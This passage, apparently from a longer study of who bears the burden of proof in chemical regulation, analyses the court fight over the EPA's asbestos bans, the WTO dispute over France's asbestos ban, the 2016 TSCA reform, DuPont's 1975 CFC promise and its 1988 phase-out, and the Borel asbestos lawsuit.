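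That comparison was unfair to the EPA. The 20 deaths came from the PVC industry as a whole, and only deaths from the extra PVC made to replace asbestos pipe should count against the ban. The agency had also found that controls could cut the 20 deaths to one. But the EPA hadn't estimated the deaths from the extra PVC, so Smith had no better figure to use. The pipe ban would have failed on its cost even if the substitutes had been harmless.

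### Brakes, the EPA's best case

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives the EPA expected to save, and at a much lower cost per life. Smith called this the most impressive part of the agency's work. If the companies had disputed only the numbers, he wrote, the judges would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes.

The judges rejected the ban on asbestos brakes because the substitutes might be unsafe. The EPA had paid for a study by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which found that most new cars could have asbestos-free brakes by 1991. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes. Replacing the brakes on older cars was harder, because engineers had designed them around asbestos's excellent insulation. According to the study, substitutes might or might not be safe in those cars, and more research was needed. One of its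 authors testified that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh any health benefit.

The EPA answered that the federal highway safety agency would soon regulate the new brakes. Smith replied that the problem might be technical and that a future rule could not settle it. The EPA had also not evaluated the cancer risk of the replacement fibers. Smith wrote that "a death is a death," whether asbestos or its substitute causes it.

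The court did not require the EPA to find and test every substitute. The agency's duty began once a company presented credible evidence that the likely replacement was dangerous. The EPA then had to answer with substantial evidence, a much higher standard than the company had to meet. Rothschild argues that the judges were also too ready to find the companies' evidence credible. The EPA had concluded that the science did not show the substitutes to be as carcinogenic as asbestos, and drivers in Europe were already using asbestos-free brakes.

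The EPA had tried to shift part of the burden of proof to companies by letting them apply for a waiver if no good substitute appeared in time. A company would then have to show that it still needed asbestos. The agency argued that the waiver allowed it to ban products that had no substitute yet. Smith rejected this argument because TSCA left the burden with the EPA.

### Was the court wrong, or was the EPA's case weak?

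The history of TSCA gives critics of the ruling a good argument. The House committee that reported on the bill in 1976 wrote that balancing risks and costs did not require a formal analysis that put a monetary value on the risks. The words "least burdensome" can mean just that the EPA should choose the milder of two measures that both protect people adequately, and they don't explicitly require it to calculate the costs and benefits of every measure on the list. Smith acknowledged that Congress had not demanded a full cost-benefit analysis, but it is hard to see how the EPA could have followed his instructions without doing one.

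On the other side, the Senate sponsor of the "least burdensome" clause had said he did not want the EPA to impose a control if a milder one would be effective. An agency can't know whether a milder control would be effective without studying one. In 1993 Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, criticized the ban as a great effort that saved very few lives at high cost.

Smith did defer to the agency on much of the science. He rejected the industry's claims that some types of asbestos or lengths of fiber should be regulated less strictly. He also upheld the EPA's power to ban products that companies had stopped making and uses that nobody had invented yet, and those parts of the ban survived.

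Rothschild's archival research supports parts of both views. She shows that nearly seven of the EPA's ten years of work on the rule went to failed talks with the industry, obstruction by the White House budget office and the hearings that TSCA required, rather than to building its case. The EPA had two rules ready in the spring of 1984 that together would have banned nearly all uses. The Asbestos Information Association, the manufacturers' trade group, and the Canadian embassy lobbied the budget office, which had 60 days to review the rules. In September the office told the EPA that it did not intend to release them. It wanted OSHA to handle asbestos through workplace limits. The EPA was able to propose a ban in January 1986 only after a congressional investigation.

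The delay weakened the EPA's case. In 1984 the agency estimated that its rules would prevent 2,279 deaths. OSHA then tightened its limits, and the EPA assumed that most employers would comply, so by 1986 the estimate had fallen to about 1,000. By 1989 companies had stopped making several major asbestos products, and the estimate had fallen to at most 202. Asbestos had already killed many people by then, but those deaths could not count in favor of a ban on future sales.

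The EPA also hurt its own case. Its toxic substances office objected on principle to putting a price on life, so it reported large costs and a small number of prevented deaths, without giving those deaths a dollar value. It left out deaths from asbestosis and deaths among people who did not work with asbestos. Rothschild calculates that if the agency had included them in 1984 and valued each life at $3.7 million, the benefits would have been about $7.5 billion, compared with costs of $5.8 billion.

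Her calculation shows that the EPA could have made a much better case, but not that it would have won. She assumes that the ban would have prevented nearly all deaths from asbestos in city air, although some of that asbestos came from buildings and vehicles already in use. For the final 1989 rule, she values the 202 lives at about $330 million, less than the $450 million cost, so the ban breaks even only if the uncounted deaths are added. A total for the whole ban also doesn't answer Smith's objection to banning particular products. Most of the benefits came from banning asbestos brakes, and a good case for doing that doesn't justify spending at least $72 million per life saved to ban asbestos shingles.

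On balance, the court was right to send back the rules on pipe and shingles but much less convincing on brakes, where the EPA had strong evidence and the danger from substitutes was uncertain. Smith's demand that the agency rule out every alternative went well beyond what he needed to decide the case.

### What the EPA did afterwards

The EPA asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court refused, and the government did not take the case to the Supreme Court. The agency's general counsel, E. Donald Elliott, thought the judges mainly wanted some evidence that the EPA had considered milder measures, and he suggested reissuing the ban. But Rothschild found that the staff were demoralized and that the political appointees had little interest. One of the appointees, Linda Fisher, recalled that companies were abandoning asbestos faster than the EPA could write a rule.

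American asbestos consumption had peaked in 1973 and fallen by more than two-thirds by the early 1980s, but that was no reason to stop regulating other chemicals. Yet EPA officials told the GAO in 1994 that, because of the court's reading of the law, they would probably not attempt another comprehensive ban under this part of TSCA. The agency did not try again before Congress changed the law in 2016. Rothschild thinks the ruling was partly an excuse, because the agency could have met the court's main objections with a few intermediate options and a better count of deaths. Even so, because the agency believed it could not win, it acted much as it would have if the law had forbidden another ban.

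### Who had to prove what in Europe

Canada mined most of the asbestos that the United States imported, and a Canadian mining company had joined the challenge to the 1989 ban. The Fifth Circuit refused to hear the company because TSCA protects only American interests. Judge Smith noted that the world trade agreement had its own procedure for disputes. Canada used that procedure a few years later against France, which had banned asbestos from January 1997.

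The French ban covered all types of asbestos, with temporary exceptions for chrysotile products that had no safer substitute. To use an exception, a company had to file a declaration with evidence that its product met the conditions. This was similar to the EPA's waiver, and it put the burden of proof on the company. The European Union (EU) had already banned the other types of asbestos, and in 1999 it ordered its members to ban chrysotile by 2005, with an exception for existing chlorine plants that used asbestos filters.

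At the World Trade Organization (WTO), Canada argued that France was discriminating against chrysotile in favor of competing fibers such as cellulose and glass. It also argued that "controlled use" would protect people well enough, essentially the industry's argument in the American case. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected Canada's complaint in March 2001. The judges held that Canada had not met its burden of proving that asbestos and the competing fibers were similar products, partly because asbestos causes cancer and its competitors had not been shown to carry the same risk.

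The EU, which defended the French ban, had to make a plausible case that the ban was necessary to protect health. All four scientists the WTO panel consulted agreed that chrysotile cement products were dangerous. The EU argued that controlled use could not protect builders, repairers and people working on their own homes, and Canada failed to refute this. The Appellate Body held that a country does not have to quantify the risk and may choose its own level of protection. France could therefore aim to stop the spread of asbestos disease altogether, the kind of goal that Smith said Congress had not set for the EPA. The judges also accepted that a country may replace a very risky product with a less risky one without showing that the replacement is harmless.

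Much of the contrast arises because the two tribunals were deciding different questions. Smith had to decide whether the EPA had followed instructions from Congress, while the WTO had to decide whether a trading partner could force a government to change its policy. The same hazard and the same "controlled use" argument can therefore lead to opposite results when the law assigns the burden differently, though the WTO's approval does not show that the French ban would have passed a cost-benefit test.

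### The 2016 reform

Congress did not amend TSCA until June 2016. By then the states had passed more than 1,100 laws and other measures on toxic chemicals, and the chemical industry wanted a single national system. The new law removed the words "least burdensome" and the requirement for trial-like hearings. The EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough to eliminate that risk. It considers costs and alternatives only when choosing the restrictions.

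In return, Democrats accepted limits on state law. If the EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot restrict that use, but restrictions they adopted before April 22, 2016, remain in force.

Rothschild thinks the Democrats made a bad bargain because they wrongly saw cost-benefit analysis as the main reason the asbestos ban failed. The EPA still has to decide which people and exposures to count and whether to assume workers wear respirators, and in the 1980s the same choices shrank the estimate of lives saved. She would have preferred the European approach, which makes companies show that a chemical's benefits outweigh its harm. Congress left the burden of proof for existing chemicals with the EPA but changed what the agency has to prove.

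### The 2024 ban and the lawsuits against it

Asbestos was one of the first ten chemicals the EPA reviewed under the new law. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile. The ban applied to replacement brakes and oil-rig brake blocks six months after the rule took effect, and to most sheet gaskets after two years. Chlorine producers, the only companies still importing raw asbestos, generally have until 2029 to replace their asbestos filters, and a company that converts several plants may have until 2036 to convert the last one.

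Groups on all sides seemed to have a reason to sue over the 2024 rule. Engelhardt recounts that the chemical industry wanted the court to strike down the parts affecting chlorine and chemical production, the steelworkers' union wanted interim protection for more workers, and doctors, firefighters and public health groups complained that the EPA had not banned other types and uses of asbestos. Mondaq's *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused As Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance* reports that in June 2025 the agency asked the court to put the case on hold while it reconsidered the rule, which it said might take up to 30 months. The agency dropped that plan the following month, and the ban stayed in place.

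The Fifth Circuit dismissed every petition against the EPA's asbestos rule for lack of standing, without deciding whether the EPA had proved enough. A few days before the hearing in June 2026, the judges told the parties to be ready to discuss standing, which the EPA had not initially raised. To have standing, a challenger must show with specific evidence that the rule injures it or its members. The chemical industry groups' opening brief addressed this in two sentences and named no member company. The court refused to consider evidence they filed after the hearing and dismissed the petitions on November 19, writing "We require evidence," as quoted in National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

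The 2024 ban was in force at the end of November 2026. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The deadline for new challenges passed in 2024, although the losing parties could still seek a rehearing or Supreme Court review.

Courts can still strike down chemical bans, even though Congress removed the "least burdensome" clause in 2016. On September 15, 2026, a different panel of the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The EPA had judged the chemical as a whole instead of use by use, and had not assumed that workers wore protective equipment. It had also justified its outright bans by assuming that companies could not comply with stricter exposure limits. The court held that this approach exceeded the agency's authority and lacked substantial evidence.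 National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* compares the decision's possible effect to that of the 1991 ruling.

Other Fifth Circuit panels must follow that decision, and a challenge to the EPA's rule on the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene is pending there. Other circuits can disagree. Companies are challenging the rule on trichloroethylene, an industrial degreaser, in the Third Circuit, where the EPA has asked for a pause until December 31, 2026, while it considers how to respond to the decision.

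## DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs, and why it was kept only in 1988

Asbestos had killed many thousands of people before the EPA tried to ban it, but American agencies banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 because of a prediction from chemistry that the gases would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured any such damage or found anyone it had made ill. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had responded to the same prediction by promising to stop making the gases if good evidence showed that they endangered health. It did not announce that it would stop until March 1988.

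### A prediction from chemistry

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in air far from any source, using an instrument he had invented that could detect a few parts per trillion. The amount roughly matched the total ever released, so the gases were hardly breaking down. Lovelock thought such inert gases posed no threat. Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up, and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

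CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and they take several years to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light splits them only above about 25 kilometers. Each chlorine atom it frees can then go through a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The cycle turns an ozone molecule and a single oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat the cycle until it forms hydrogen chloride and sinks back toward the ground. According to Science News' *Freon*, Rowland expected the ozone layer to lose 10 percent within 50 years if CFC production kept growing by 9 percent a year.

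In 1975, any ozone loss caused by CFCs was too small to distinguish from natural variation. In the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere's *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), thirteen government bodies estimated that CFCs had destroyed between 0.5 and 1 percent of the ozone, and possibly 2 percent. Ozone over the middle latitudes varies by about 10 percent from day to day in winter and by 25 percent between seasons. It had also risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970, probably for natural reasons. The task force concluded that the average would have to fall by 5 to 10 percent, and stay down for several years, before anyone could confidently blame human activity.

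Waiting for that measurement would have been harmful. Because CFCs take years to rise, ozone would keep falling for about a decade after the last release and might need a century or more to recover. Even if releases stayed at the 1972 rate, the task force expected an eventual loss of about 7 percent. It estimated the effect on health from geography, since rates of the milder skin cancers double with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude toward the equator. Each 1 percent of ozone lost would add about 6,000 cases a year among light-skinned Americans (range 2,100 to 15,000). At 6,000 cases per 1 percent, a 7 percent loss would add about 42,000 cases a year to the existing 300,000.

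### A promise without a judge

DuPont at first dismissed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. In 1974 Raymond McCarthy, one of its vice presidents, told Congress that the theory was "purely speculative", with no concrete evidence behind it, according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

DuPont made the promise in an advertisement in the *New York Times* on June 30, 1975. It wrote that if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". Greenpeace (1997) reproduces the wording in a paper attacking the company, but DuPont's chairman reaffirmed the commitment in 1988, so the promise itself is not in dispute.

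DuPont had manufactured tetraethyl lead for Ethyl, and it was offering much the same bargain as Kehoe had 50 years earlier. Sales would continue until somebody showed a hazard, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. "Reputable evidence" was a less strict test than Kehoe's demand for an "actual hazard", and DuPont was helping to pay for published research through the Fluorocarbon Panel. But the advertisement did not specify who would decide whether evidence was reputable, or how large the hazard had to be. Another version of the promise that year, quoted in Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), required "credible research" to show a "significant threat" to health or the environment. In the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975), a witness assures lawmakers that DuPont would withdraw its products voluntarily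 if studies showed harm.

These gaps mattered as soon as evidence arrived. In 1976 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, agreed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. According to Time's *Environment Ozone Alert*, it found that releases at the 1973 rate could eventually remove up to 7 percent of the ozone layer. This was reputable evidence in the ordinary sense of the phrase. DuPont kept making CFCs, and in 1979 it was still objecting that nobody had detected any ozone loss and that every figure rested on uncertain projections. In effect, the company accepted only a measured loss as evidence. By the task force's estimate, that could mean waiting until 5 to 10 percent of the ozone had gone, with more losses already on the way.

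DuPont used a calculation to argue that waiting would do little harm. Richard Ward, one of its chemists, told the cosmetics trade that if a decision waited until 1978, CFCs from all uses worldwide would destroy at most an extra 0.5 percent of the ozone. American spray cans alone would account for just over 0.1 percent, which would expose a person to as much extra ultraviolet light as moving eight miles south. Ward (1976), in *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, added that new chemistry would probably lower these estimates.

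Ward's comparison fairly describes the risk to one person. Across the population, though, the task force's middle estimate was that a lasting ozone loss of 0.5 percent would cause about 3,000 extra skin cancers a year among light-skinned Americans. The calculation also assumed that research would settle the question by 1978, but DuPont wrote in 1986 that resolving the main uncertainties could take decades.

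Ward also said the industry supported a bill requiring an agency to find "probable harm" before restricting CFCs. He called this requirement the "positive burden of proof". It was a lower standard than Kehoe's, but it still left the burden on the government.

### Restricting spray cans before the proof

Environmentalists wanted the opposite rule. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, to ban CFC sprays immediately (*Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The commission rejected the petition in July 1975.

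The federal task force had by then proposed something in between. It wanted agencies to restrict most uses that released the gases unless new evidence removed the concern, and it considered January 1978 a reasonable starting date. The National Academy of Sciences would first have to confirm the task force's assessment. If the academy agreed that the theory was sound but the research stayed inconclusive, the plan would restrict CFCs, whereas the Kehoe rule would have left them on sale.

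The task force defended this by citing the delay between cause and effect. Many of the people harmed in 10 to 40 years would not be those who had used the sprays, and in 100 years almost none would be. By the time anyone could measure the damage, much of it would be irreversible. The task force still wanted "great caution" toward poorly supported hypotheses, and thought it might be necessary to act only on a well-founded theory that experiments had confirmed.

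The chemical industry accused the task force of prejudging the matter and argued that CFCs were innocent until conclusively proven guilty. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, saw no good reason to wait for the academy, which was only going to review existing studies, as the task force had just done. He suspected the delay was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that wanted proof of harm. He also doubted that a ban would survive in court, because the first *Ethyl* ruling had just required evidence of past harm. The full court's reversal in March 1976 removed much of that doubt, and in 1977 Congress put the same precautionary wording into a new part of the Clean Air Act on the ozone layer.

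DuPont's customers acted faster than any agency. In June 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays. Worldwide CFC releases had been growing by about 10 percent a year, but fell by about 15 percent between 1974 and 1975, and the whole decline was in the United States, according to Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*.

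Almost every American manufacturer had already switched when federal agencies banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978 (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The EPA issued its part of the ban under TSCA, the law under which it later lost the asbestos case.

A low standard of proof was easy to accept here because the ban cost so little. Sprays used about half of American CFC production, and more than 90 percent of that went into hairspray, deodorant and other personal products. Pumps and sticks did the same job, often for less money. Bradford Hill's example of the workplace oil fits this case. The industry had warned of much larger losses. A DuPont spokesman said CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans, and the industry told the task force that the figure was more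 than a million jobs, only 4,000 of them in making the gases. The agencies left CFCs alone in refrigerators and air conditioners, where the task force heard of no suitable substitute for most uses.

### How the forecasts fell and DuPont dropped its search for substitutes

Estimates of the eventual ozone loss changed several times over the next few years, but they are only roughly comparable because they are based on different assumptions about future production.

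| Year | Who made the estimate | Predicted loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland | 10% within 50 years |
| 1975 | Federal task force | about 7% eventually |
| 1976 | National Research Council | up to 7% eventually |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16% |
| 1982–83 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |

After the 16 percent forecast, the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its limits to other uses and eventually ban the gases. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the plan. The EPA never adopted it, but the lobbying was hardly necessary. The public had lost interest once CFC spray cans were gone, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the next two forecasts were far lower.

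DuPont's search for substitutes stopped at about the same time. It had begun in the mid-1970s as what Ward called a contingency plan. The chemists concentrated on compounds containing hydrogen, because a reactive molecule in the lower atmosphere breaks down most of the gas before it can reach the ozone layer. By 1980 they had published a list of candidates that would work in some uses. The company then stopped funding the work. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that the substitutes could never compete because they cost more than CFCs. Greenpeace blames Reagan's election, which removed the political pressure.

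Both explanations are probably right. A more expensive refrigerant sells only if governments restrict the cheap one, and DuPont was lobbying against that restriction. Its promise to stop once there was proof gave it little reason to have a replacement ready, and in 1986 it estimated that it still needed about five years to bring one to market.

Meanwhile, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam was offsetting the American cuts in CFC use in spray cans. World production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, then returned to that level by the middle of the decade. European companies had also kept filling spray cans with CFCs. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which obliged them to cooperate on research and share information. It set no limit on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex. President Reagan sent it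 to the Senate that September and, in his message (Reagan Library, 1985), called it a foundation for joint efforts against "potential" harm.

### From the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol

Two months after the Vienna agreement, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this. Scientists at several research stations had recorded a drop of about 20 percent in 1981, but none had published it or checked with the other stations. Japanese scientists described the loss in 1984 without recognizing its importance.

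Farman blamed CFCs, but Andersen and colleagues note that he had no proof. Other scientists suspected natural changes in the atmosphere. The "ozone hole" still transformed the politics. By 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September the company came out in favor of international limits. In a statement sent out with a letter dated September 26, DuPont said that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years, and that models predicted no significant change for several decades at current emissions. DuPont was therefore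 supporting limits even though, on its own reading of the evidence, nobody had yet shown a hazard.

By 1986 DuPont had changed its view of the uncertainty. In the 1970s it had argued that research would give answers fairly soon, so waiting would do no harm. Now it argued that good answers were many years away and that nobody could name a safe rate of growth, so it would be "prudent" to limit emissions in the meantime. This reasoning was close to the precautionary principle, though DuPont accepted only a cap on emissions and still saw no immediate danger.

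The cap grew during the negotiations. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within about a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years and European producers wanted room to grow. Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus introduced bills to phase out CFCs. According to Stars and Stripes (1987), Chafee said production would have to fall 85 percent immediately just to keep the concentration of CFCs in the air from rising, and he hoped the bills would put pressure on other governments. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), officials asked how likely a CFC treaty was to take effect in time for the EPA's own rules. The prospect of separate American rules was therefore part of the talks.

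On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving CFC production over about ten years. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join and gave developing countries more time to comply. According to GAO, it came into force on January 1, 1989.

The signatories did not yet know what had caused the ozone hole, and research aircraft were flying through it that month. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the expedition ended in October with findings that chlorine chemicals were the main cause, and a scientific conference confirmed them in November. Governments had agreed to halve production based on the 1974 theory, measurements of CFCs accumulating in the air, and models of what continued growth would do. They could agree before they had proof because they could revise the treaty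 as they learned more. In 1988 they set up expert panels to review the science and the available substitutes, and they have since strengthened the treaty through five amendments.

### Three weeks in March 1988

On February 22, 1988, Baucus and two Republican senators, Robert Stafford and Dave Durenberger, challenged DuPont to honor its 1975 promise. Heckert, by now DuPont's chairman, replied on March 4. He repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", and argued that nobody could say how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*).

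The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Antarctic results, which scientists had confirmed four months earlier. DuPont may have reasoned that ozone loss over an almost empty continent did not endanger health, or that nobody had yet separated the effect of CFCs elsewhere from natural changes. The word "reputable" left such points open, so Heckert could decide them in the company's favor.

In the middle of the month the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported ozone loss over populated areas. Ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and by up to 6 percent in winter. The panel could detect a smaller loss than the 5 to 10 percent that the task force had thought detectable because it had about 11 more years of data and could subtract known natural cycles. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He presumably knew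 where its work was heading when Heckert signed the refusal, but it is unclear whether Heckert did.

Steed and McFarland recommended that DuPont curtail CFC production. On March 24, less than three weeks after the refusal, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Its own analysis showed that the rate of ozone destruction would still more than double over the next century under the Montreal Protocol. The senators' letter had embarrassed the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont officials denied that the letter had influenced the decision, but when they visited Senate offices that day to explain the new policy, they did not visit Stafford, who had initiated the letter.

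DuPont acted in 1988 on less evidence than its promise literally required. The panel had measured ozone loss but not illness, and nobody had identified a skin cancer caused by that loss. The company accepted that thinner ozone lets in more ultraviolet light and that ultraviolet light causes cancer. It could have reasoned the same way in 1976, using a forecast of ozone loss instead of a measurement.

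### Testing the explanations against the dates

DuPont and the people who have studied it explain the change differently. The table lists four of DuPont's decisions alongside what the company knew and the pressure it faced.

| Decision | Evidence about ozone | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the search for substitutes, early 1980s | Forecasts of loss falling | Weak; Reagan administration opposed to new limits |
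| Supports international limits, September 1986 | Ozone hole of unknown cause; no measured global loss | EPA and environmental groups pressing for cuts |
| Refuses to stop production, March 4, 1988 | Chlorine confirmed as the main cause of the hole | Treaty signed; senators demanding a phase-out |
| Announces a phase-out, March 24, 1988 | Loss measured over the Northern Hemisphere | Treaty approved by the Senate; stricter bills pending |

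DuPont said it acted on the science. Heckert said later that the company hadn't hesitated once hard evidence appeared, and a colleague told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. In 2007 DuPont again told Congress that it had based the 1988 decision on science. This explanation fits March 1988 well, because the panel's report was the only large change between DuPont's refusal and its announcement, but it fits September 1986 badly, because DuPont was then still denying that anyone had measured a global loss. The review by Steed and McFarland did consider something new, that CFC production was growing again, but since 1974 the prediction had included a warning about growing production.

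Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize DuPont's financial motives. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, when the collapse of the American spray-can market left producers with too much capacity. Prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could compete because the substitutes were difficult to make. Buyers would accept the higher price because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Greenpeace's paper, *Du Pont*, quotes the head of the Freon division on the "tremendous market potential" once regulation had removed most of a $3 billion business.

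The dates complicate this explanation. CFCs were already a poor business when DuPont gave up on substitutes in the early 1980s, so low profits alone did not push the company to change. By 1986 governments seemed likely to take the cheap product off the market, which made the expensive ones worth developing. The profit motive also doesn't explain why DuPont publicly refused on March 4, 1988 to stop making CFCs if it already planned to profit from stopping. Maxwell and Briscoe answer that DuPont really made the decision in 1986 and that the announcement only sped up the change. DuPont may already have chosen to move away from CFCs by then, but it had wanted a slow transition, and the sudden announcement worried customers who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs.

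DuPont spent a decade disputing the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and during that time it stopped funding work on replacement chemicals. This rules out the later claim by some skeptics that producers invented the ozone scare to sell those replacements.

Maxwell and Briscoe also point to the fear of American rules that would bind only American producers. Those producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the 1978 ban, while their European rivals carried on. By 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. This fear best explains why DuPont asked for a treaty, and why it told Congress in 1987 that no crisis justified "unilateral regulation". The Senate bills can't have caused the shift, since Chafee and Baucus introduced them several months after it, though they probably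 helped American negotiators later. Fear of American rules does less to explain why DuPont went well beyond the treaty's requirements in March 1988.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. The network collected the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced the timing and strictness of the rules, mainly by persuading the American government and DuPont. McFarland's seat on the panel, for example, meant that DuPont heard the findings from one of its own scientists. Officials in different governments also relied on the same experts, which helps to explain how those governments could sign a treaty before the proof was complete. But many of these scientists had been giving the same warning since the 1970s, and between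 1980 and 1985 they won only a convention that set no limits. Their influence seems to have depended on the alarm over the ozone hole and on EPA leaders who were willing to listen.

The dates suggest that DuPont's two steps had different causes. The 1986 change came mostly from the threat of regulation and the chance to sell substitutes, and the scientists' review gave the company a respectable reason for it. In March 1988 the new measurements were decisive, but by then DuPont had already found a way to do without CFCs.

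### A phase-out without a date

When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, it did not say in what year. It hoped to have alternative refrigerants within five years, the time it needed to test their toxicity and build new plants. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont testified that moving the end of production up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". That June, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to end CFC production by 2000.

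The disruption did not come. DuPont had expected to supply electronics companies with a new solvent, but they switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards. Andersen and colleagues report that only about 15 percent of the uses that once depended on ozone-depleting chemicals moved to other fluorinated gases. In 1991 DuPont urged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and President George H. W. Bush then set the American deadline at the end of 1995, 20 years after DuPont made its promise public.

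People still disputed the evidence after production ended. On September 20, 1995, a House subcommittee invited both opponents and supporters of the ban to debate whether CFCs deplete ozone, according to the American Institute of Physics. Three weeks later, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for showing that they do.

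## Asbestos lawsuits: proof after the injury

Asbestos workers could usually show what had made them ill, and from the 1970s they and their widows sued the manufacturers under tort law, the rules under which injured people can claim money from whoever wrongfully hurt them. A skin-cancer patient would have had little hope of winning a similar suit against DuPont over CFCs, because nobody could tell which cancers a thinner ozone layer had caused.

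Tort law fits easily with a proof-of-harm rule, because the injured person has to prove the case after the sale, normally on the balance of probabilities. A sick insulation worker had to show that the product was dangerous, that its maker knew or should have known this and had not warned him properly, and that he would have avoided the dust if properly warned. He also had to connect his illness to that maker's product and sue before the legal deadline. Workers' compensation laws generally barred suits against an employer, so the early plaintiffs were often insulators, whose employers bought asbestos products from other companies.

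### What Clarence Borel had to prove

The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) opened the way for later asbestos lawsuits. Clarence Borel had installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, since 1936. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in early 1969. A year later surgeons removed one of his lungs, and he was found to have mesothelioma as well. He died before the trial, and his widow took over the case.

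Borel had sued eleven manufacturers. Four settled, the judge cleared a fifth, and the jury found the other six liable. It set the damages at $79,436.

Texas law required a seller to warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee, so the six companies argued on appeal that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. One of their own expert witnesses, however, agreed that the link between asbestos dust and asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s. The companies also relied on a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards, which had found three cases of asbestosis among the insulation workers and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men in the survey had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes 10 to 25 years or more to appear.

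Judge John Minor Wisdom went further than the case needed, writing that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product. It must keep up with the science, and the law presumes that it knows what the science has established. It must also test the product, and do more research the greater the danger. None of the six manufacturers had tested what its insulation did to the men who installed it, or checked whether their exposure exceeded the limit industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. Wisdom wrote that a company could not leave it to others "to sound the hue and cry" and had to show that its own conduct matched its duty.

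Kehoe had offered to stop selling leaded gasoline if someone else produced evidence that it was dangerous. Under *Borel*, waiting for someone else to find the hazard did not excuse a company, but this rule applied only after the injury, when a court decided who should pay for the damage.

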